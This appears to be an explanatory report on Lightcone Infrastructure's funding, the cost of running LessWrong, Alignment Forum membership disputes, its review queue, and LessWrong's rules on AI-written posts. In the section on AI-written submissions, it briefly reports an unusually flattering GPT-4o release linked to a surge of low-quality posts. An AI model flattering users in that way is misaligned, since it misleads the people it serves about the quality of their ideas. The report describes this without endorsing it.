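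Even the shares of credit that Lightcone claims for other projects are uncertain. It claims about 35% of the credit for *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party for which it built the website in a week. It claims about 30% for AI 2027, but the AI Futures team, which wrote the scenario, put Lightcone's share closer to 15%, according to a footnote to the fundraiser. No other claim has a published estimate from the project's own team.

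Habryka calculated that AI 2027 could justify Lightcone's whole budget two or three times over, by comparing the time people spent reading it with the audience and budget of 80,000 Hours. If Lightcone gets 15% of the credit, AI 2027 would justify the budget only about once. Credit for the Alignment Forum is at least as hard to divide among hundreds of authors, the researchers who replied to them, MIRI and Lightcone.

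### Could LessWrong cost much less?

Mikhail Samin, who has publicly advised against donating to Lightcone, argues that LessWrong costs much less to run than Lightcone spends. He also thinks the writers and the community deserve most of the credit for the site's value. Most of his other objections concern Habryka's conduct and who may use the campus, which have little to do with the forum.

Another critic, commenting on the December 2025 fundraiser, argued that LessWrong is a website and need not cost $1.4 million a year. The critic said that sites of its size could run on a tenth or even a hundredth of that, and that Lightcone had chosen its "extremely onerous" approach to managing the community. The critic also objected that donors who valued only LessWrong had to pay for everything else.

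Habryka replied that this was "just really not true". He described LessWrong as complex software with many users, and said he knew of nothing comparable that ran so cheaply. He agreed that an ordinary forum package without moderation would cost far less, but said forums run that way had been declining for decades. To keep attracting serious writing, he argued, LessWrong had to compete with social media companies that put enormous effort into holding people's attention.

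In response to the objection about bundling, he said that money given only for LessWrong would not change Lightcone's decisions unless it exceeded what Lightcone already planned to spend there. But he cared what donors thought, and encouraged them to say so if they wanted Lightcone to spend more on the site.

The critic's starting figure of $1.4 million is too high, because it was the minimum Lightcone said it needed to survive as a whole, including the campus. The proposed savings would still be drastic compared with the true cost of LessWrong. A tenth of $1.4 million is $140,000, less than the average cost of one Lightcone employee in the 2024 budget, and a hundredth is $14,000. That could keep a site online, with volunteers doing the rest, but it would not pay anyone to develop or moderate the site full-time.

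The disagreement is about how much the paid work adds. Some of it is clearly necessary. New submissions more than tripled in 2025, many of them AI-generated text that broke the site's rules, and Lightcone built tools that cut the time needed to check them by about 40%. The EA Forum has also used LessWrong's code since 2019, so the development work benefits more than Lightcone's own sites. Other spending is easier to question. Rebuilding the software took about eight months of staff time, and Habryka reported that his team disagreed about whether it was worthwhile.

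Friendly critics have suggested smaller cuts. One proposed halving salaries, which averaged about $230,000 in the 2024 budget. Lightcone's policy is to pay roughly 70% of what its staff could earn in industry, and Habryka said pay had drifted below that. One donor decided not to give in 2025, after giving $100,000 the year before. The donor would have preferred one or two people to keep LessWrong in "maintenance mode" while the rest did research or built something new. A team member replied that often only one or two core staff were focusing on LessWrong anyway. If that is right, a small LessWrong team might be closer to current practice than the 2024 plan's figure of 65% of staff time suggests.

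A minimal budget would protect the Alignment Forum's old posts better than its new discussion. Old posts cost little to store, and researchers could go on reading and citing them. New discussion depends more on people who keep out spam, maintain the software and decide which contributors to trust.

### Reviewing the posts themselves

Surveys of careers and budgets can't show whether the research on the forum is any good. Someone would have to examine the posts to find out. Some people in the field have tried to review alignment posts for quality, but the effort met the objection that reviewers would need better judgement than the authors.

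The objection is serious for the theoretical work the forum specialises in, where researchers disagree about what counts as progress. It is much less convincing for narrower checks, because a reader can find an error in a proof, point out earlier work or fail to reproduce an experiment without being a better researcher than the author.

Habryka wanted to encourage that narrower kind of review. In the 2024 appeal he rejected anonymous peer review before publication, because he thought good reviewers should get public credit and bad ones should be identifiable. He wanted more people to criticise research closely, suggest improvements and try to replicate important results, but wrote that the field gave them very little incentive to do so. He listed a better review system among the things he wished he had time and money to build, but warned that Lightcone might well not prioritise any of them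 in the next year or two. The leading projects in his plans for 2026 were instead AI tools for LessWrong, helping donors to distribute large sums, and public communication about AI risk.

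## Why is membership restricted, and how can non-members take part?

Lightcone restricts membership mainly because the researchers it consulted before the launch did not want to join an open forum. Members can also promote other people's work, so Lightcone admits only those whose judgement it trusts. People have objected since at least 2019, often less because the standard for membership was high than because it was hard to find out what the standard was.

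### Haphazard promotion and a like-minded audience

In 2019 a LessWrong user who was not a member of the Alignment Forum complained that promotion to it "seems haphazard". Moderators had promoted one of the user's posts, on decision theories, but not three others that the user considered more relevant. The user wanted to know how moderators chose posts, or to have some control over the choice. Otherwise they wanted all their work taken off the forum, so that visitors would not judge it by an unrepresentative sample.

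A member of the team replied with a list of eight people who could promote posts. The user still could not tell whether all eight had read and rejected a post or, as was usually the case, nobody had noticed it. One of the eight admitted to promoting posts "pretty haphazardly" and was not sure they had ever promoted one they didn't know about before it appeared. An outsider with no contacts in the field therefore had little chance of having a post promoted, however good it was.

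Also in 2019, Rohin Shah, who was already a member and one of the eight promoters, complained about the audience. He said that most people on LessWrong and the forum shared assumptions about AI safety that he did not, which he loosely called the MIRI viewpoint. People with this viewpoint focused strongly on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which describe an agent's goals as numbers to maximise. They also tended to want precision where he would have settled for robustness to errors.

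Shah looked through the last 20 or so posts on the forum and put all of them in this camp, except for newsletters and a retrospective. In his own *Value Learning* sequence, the chapter with the view he most wanted to convey received fewer votes than most of the material leading up to it. He suspected that the atmosphere discouraged other researchers focused on machine learning even more than it discouraged him.

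Opening membership might not have solved this. Shah thought recruiting people with other views would help him, but he was unsure whether it was a good idea overall, because discussion across the divide was already hard. The moderators also made some effort to protect minority approaches. In one case they moved a member's comment off the forum, leaving it on LessWrong, because it dismissed another group's whole way of thinking in a few lines. A moderator explained that several research programmes could share the forum only if people avoided "this sort of sniping", and the member agreed.

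Still, the complaint bears on how Lightcone chooses members. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, a researcher is likely to be offered membership only after several existing members are excited about their work. If those members mostly think alike, they will tend to be excited by the work of people who think as they do.

### Peter Hase's three applications

Peter Hase, a PhD student working on interpretability, applied for membership three times without getting a reply. He described the experience in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards* (2021). He and Owen Shen, who was already a member, had been preparing a long review of the field with summaries of 70 papers.

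Hase sent his first two applications in 2020. In December Shen contacted a moderator he knew, who suggested posting the review on LessWrong so that the moderators could promote it. Hase and Shen declined because Shen could post it on the forum himself. Hase applied again, explaining the collaboration, and again heard nothing. He didn't learn until the week before publication, probably six months after his first application, that people mainly became members by posting on LessWrong until the moderators chose to admit them.

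The forum listed Hase as a co-author of the finished review but did not let him answer comments on it, so Shen had to handle the comments, corrections and updates. When Shen later asked whether the review had changed anything, a moderator said that Hase would not become a member. It also emerged that nobody on the team was responsible for admitting people.

Habryka apologised and attributed some of this to mistakes. He said a bug allowed a post's main author, but not a co-author, to answer comments, and he promised to fix it that week. In replies that also appear in *All of Peter Hase's Comments + Replies*, he identified Ben Pace as the moderator Shen had contacted. Shen had sent the requests on Facebook Messenger, and Pace had treated them as informal chat among friends. Habryka said that people who used the site's chat button usually got an answer within a day, but Hase had never realised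 that it was a chat button.

Lightcone's policy, however, was that it would not necessarily reply to every application. It kept them as information for its occasional rounds of invitations. Hase pointed out that he expected a response when he pressed "submit" on an application.

He also made four broader objections. Two were the worries about LessWrong's rationalist identity and political associations, which Habryka judged a price worth paying for enough active participants. The other two were about who could take part:

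- The forum was losing contributions from people who would have engaged productively.
- Its exclusivity would damage the reputation of AI safety among other AI researchers, many of whom already considered its long-term concerns fringe. Candidates for professorships avoided the subject in their job talks for fear of losing an offer.

Habryka's main defence of restricted membership was that it filtered for quality. When his team was setting up the forum, researchers told him almost unanimously that they would not take part in an open one because nearly all open forums were so poor. He wrote that the forum's closed nature was "almost the full value-add" for them, because they could trust that what they read there was worth their time and felt comfortable sending colleagues links to it.

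This is a good argument against letting anyone post without review, which Hase had not asked for. He said a high bar was fine, but he wanted Lightcone to say how high it was, perhaps by publishing acceptance rates or examples of successful track records, and to give people a way to ask for a decision.

Habryka's comparison of members to curators explains the high bar better, but it also has a weakness. The comparison surprised one member, who had occasionally promoted comments but never anyone else's post. Habryka replied that a few users did almost all the promotion. If most members barely use this power, it is odd to let it determine who may comment freely. Lightcone could let someone post without letting them promote other people's work. Its early rules had already separated some of these permissions.

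Staff time was the hardest constraint. Hase suggested trial memberships and a separate channel on the forum for new posters. Habryka said trials would need a lot of moderation and would leave the people who failed them angrier than if they had never had one. Explaining every decision would take two or three full-time staff. He wanted to hire a small team for the forum and was open to changing its relationship with LessWrong once he had one, but he was already struggling to manage his existing staff.

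Hase asked whether his own record was good enough. Habryka said the team had considered it and decided it was not, at least without more highly relevant papers or excellent references. But he acknowledged that the team might have a blind spot, because interpretability researchers could publish in existing computer science journals more easily than theorists could, so the moderators didn't see much of their work. He thought he might one day "feel really silly" about the decision. His answer makes Shah's concern more serious, because a small group that invites people whose work it knows will make most of its mistakes about people in other parts of the field.

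### What counts as a closed forum

Hase and Habryka were partly arguing about different things. Hase called the forum closed because an ordinary researcher had no clear way to become a member, or to post and comment directly where the discussion took place. Habryka thought the important question was whether outsiders could submit their work at all, which they could do by posting it on LessWrong.

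Shah suggested that everyone stop using the word "closed" and distinguish between reading the forum and writing for it. He thought the forum had made alignment research much easier to read than academic work. By the end of the discussion, he also believed that outsiders could contribute to it more easily than to academic venues. But until then it had not occurred to Shah, one of the forum's original promoters, that posting on LessWrong counted as submitting to the forum, and he expected academics to miss this too.

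Habryka was right that posting on LessWrong is much less trouble than submitting a paper to a journal, and that readers can rarely reply beneath a published article. He compared membership to a seat on a conference committee or the editorship of a journal, which are also hard to get. But anyone can submit a paper to a conference and expect a decision. Hase said he found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference, and to discuss it there, than to get his review onto the forum.

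Shah compared the forum with the private conversations researchers have at conferences, which was a more favourable comparison. He conceded that the comparison did not fit Hase's review, which resembled a publishable survey article. An author rejected by a journal at least knows that somebody considered the work. On the forum in early 2021, silence could mean that members had rejected a post, had not seen it, or had assumed that someone else would deal with it.

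The site added to the confusion by showing a comment box to visitors who had not logged in. Steven Byrnes, who posted on the forum, noticed this. Habryka found that if a non-member wrote something, pressed "submit" and then logged in, the box disappeared and there was no obvious way to recover the text. This was another bug, and he said he would fix it. Byrnes had been planning to end some of his posts with an email address and a link to the LessWrong copy so that outsiders could respond.

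A commenter who had helped design the forum wrote that it was clear "the current system is not working". The designers had expected high standards for membership to be opaque, because it is hard to say in advance who is suitable. They had tried to compensate by making membership matter as little as possible, hoping non-members would be comfortable posting on LessWrong and waiting for promotion. The commenter still worried that a fully open forum would attract poor comments and that closing it again would be painful, but after reading the discussion was fairly persuaded that the forum should be more open in Hase's sense. The commenter did not know an easy way to achieve this.

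### The review queue and the two current routes

Lightcone introduced a review queue in August 2021. Habryka had argued against queues in his first reply to Hase, but he meant conventional ones, in which only moderators see a submission until they accept it. With such a queue, authors may spend dozens of hours on a post, wait days without any response and then find that nobody will ever read it. People who had used such systems told him they disliked them.

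Later in the same discussion, Habryka proposed a version that avoided most of this. LessWrong would publish the piece immediately, and an administrator would decide within three business days whether it should also appear on the Alignment Forum. He thought his team could probably handle the work, but said he would withdraw the system if it could not. One commenter suggested letting members process the queue, as users do on the programming site Stack Overflow. Habryka preferred to have his staff run it first and perhaps ask for volunteers after a few months.

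Hase had argued that rejected people would be less frustrated if they got even a one-sentence reason, provided they knew not to expect more. Lightcone included this in the new rules.

Non-members can now get their writing onto the forum in two ways. The older way is to publish a post or comment on LessWrong and wait for a member or administrator to promote it. Nobody is required to review it, but the author can ask for a review. In 2021 Habryka advised people to wait a day and then message the team. He was getting only one or two such requests a month and said he could easily handle ten times as many.

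In the newer route, a non-member logs in to the Alignment Forum and writes the post or comment there. It enters the review queue and also goes to LessWrong, where people can discuss it and the author can keep editing. Administrators may use that discussion when they decide whether to accept it. According to *Welcome & FAQ!*, interest from several members is a good sign. The team promises to decide within three days. An accepted piece appears on both sites. If the piece is rejected, it stays on LessWrong and the author gets at least a one-sentence explanation.

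In August 2026 the AI Alignment Forum still showed non-members a notice with these terms, which had not changed since April 2024. That is good evidence that the queue remains official policy, but not of how well it works. Lightcone does not appear to have published how many submissions it receives, how many it accepts or how often it meets the three-day deadline. The closest thing to an acceptance figure is the early batch of three or four approvals, which were for membership rather than submissions.

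The promise of immediate publication doesn't cover a new user's first post or comment, which a member of staff reviews before it goes live, as LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains. LessWrong publishes a list of what it rejects, which makes this review more transparent than the forum's membership process has been. But an academic with no history on either site probably has to pass two reviews, even though the queue was supposed to help such outsiders.

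Some regular users seem not to have known about the queue, or not to have considered it enough. In April 2023, about 20 months after the queue opened, the team discussed closing the forum, and one person in that discussion wrote, "I'm not even allowed to post on alignmentforum!" The same person listed several AI posts on LessWrong that they thought deserved more attention. Another commenter said one of these was bad because its author did not understand the basic arguments about AI risk. The first person withdrew that example but defended another. Such disagreements are normal with any filter, because people who agree that quality matters still disagree about individual posts.

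### AI-written submissions

The case for filtering is stronger now than when Hase complained. Language models caused much of the 2025 surge in submissions to LessWrong by making it easy to produce long, fluent posts with little thought. Lightcone Infrastructure reports a jump in rejected posts in March 2025, which Habryka links to the release of an unusually flattering version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Language models were also recommending LessWrong to hundreds or thousands of people a day as a good place to discuss AI, so some of the extra submissions came from genuine newcomers.

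LessWrong responded with increasingly detailed rules. *LLM acceptable use policy*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, dates the site's first policy on AI writing to 24 March 2025. Gwern had argued that people who paste unimproved AI text into discussions should be treated as spammers. LessWrong's policy bars first-time writers from using any AI-generated text.

In March 2026 LessWrong began requiring established users to put AI-written or heavily AI-edited text in a labelled block. Light editing, code and help with research are exempt. Software now rejects posts that score above a set level on an AI detector, whether or not the author is new. The team reasons that readers want to know what the author believes, and AI-written text may convey confidence the author does not have.

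Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected to the rules because he often dictates a draft, has a model tidy it up and then edits the result. He thought they would have forced him to label several of his widely read posts as AI-written, and that he would have broken the rules or published on a personal blog instead. The moderators replied that light editing of dictated text was fine and that their detector had not flagged any of those posts. They also offered to check borderline cases before publication. Nanda suggested that they reword the policy, because he had not understood from it that such editing was allowed. A less well-known researcher with the same misunderstanding might have posted elsewhere instead of raising it in the comments.

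Another user objected that labels would discourage people from using AI to produce alignment research, since readers would assume that anything in a labelled block was worthless. A moderator answered that current models could not do such research automatically, and that if they could, the site would have to rethink far more than its labels. That answer concerned the models of early 2026, so the policy may need revising as models improve. Other venues have chosen softer rules. In July 2026 the EA Forum started automatically labelling posts according to their score on Pangram, an AI-detection tool. The planned alignment journal would let authors and reviewers use AI freely but hold them responsible for the result.

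AI-written spam justifies checking submissions, but it does little to justify keeping the membership small. Moderators can easily tell someone with Hase's publication record from a stranger pasting in a chatbot's essay. Most of the spam goes to LessWrong, and reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member promotes it or the author uses the queue. But it takes up the time of people who would otherwise be answering researchers. It also makes polished writing a weaker sign of careful thought, which gives moderators more reason to rely on an author's reputation.

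A LessWrong moderator described spending 5 to 15 minutes a day on about a dozen obviously AI-written posts, or 25 to 75 seconds each. The moderator said evaluating the ideas in them properly would take many hours. Quick rejection is probably right for nearly all of these posts, but at that speed a moderator could easily miss a good idea that was presented badly.

One rejected author did accuse LessWrong of gatekeeping after the site turned down the author's proposed measure of AI alignment. A moderator had declined to read the post closely enough to judge its merits, and the author was banned after posting about the rejection in an open discussion thread. This is weaker evidence against the filter than Hase's case, because a reader who looked at the rejected post found it scattered and very hard to follow, and the author accepted the criticism. But the author had wanted that kind of feedback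 and got it only after complaining elsewhere.

Better feedback would be expensive. *An alignment journal features and policies*, which describes a planned journal, calls about $3,000 a paper a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers. The Alignment Forum published roughly 670 posts a year in its first three years. Reviewing that many at the journal's rate would cost about $2 million a year, as much as Lightcone expected to need in donations for all its projects in 2026.
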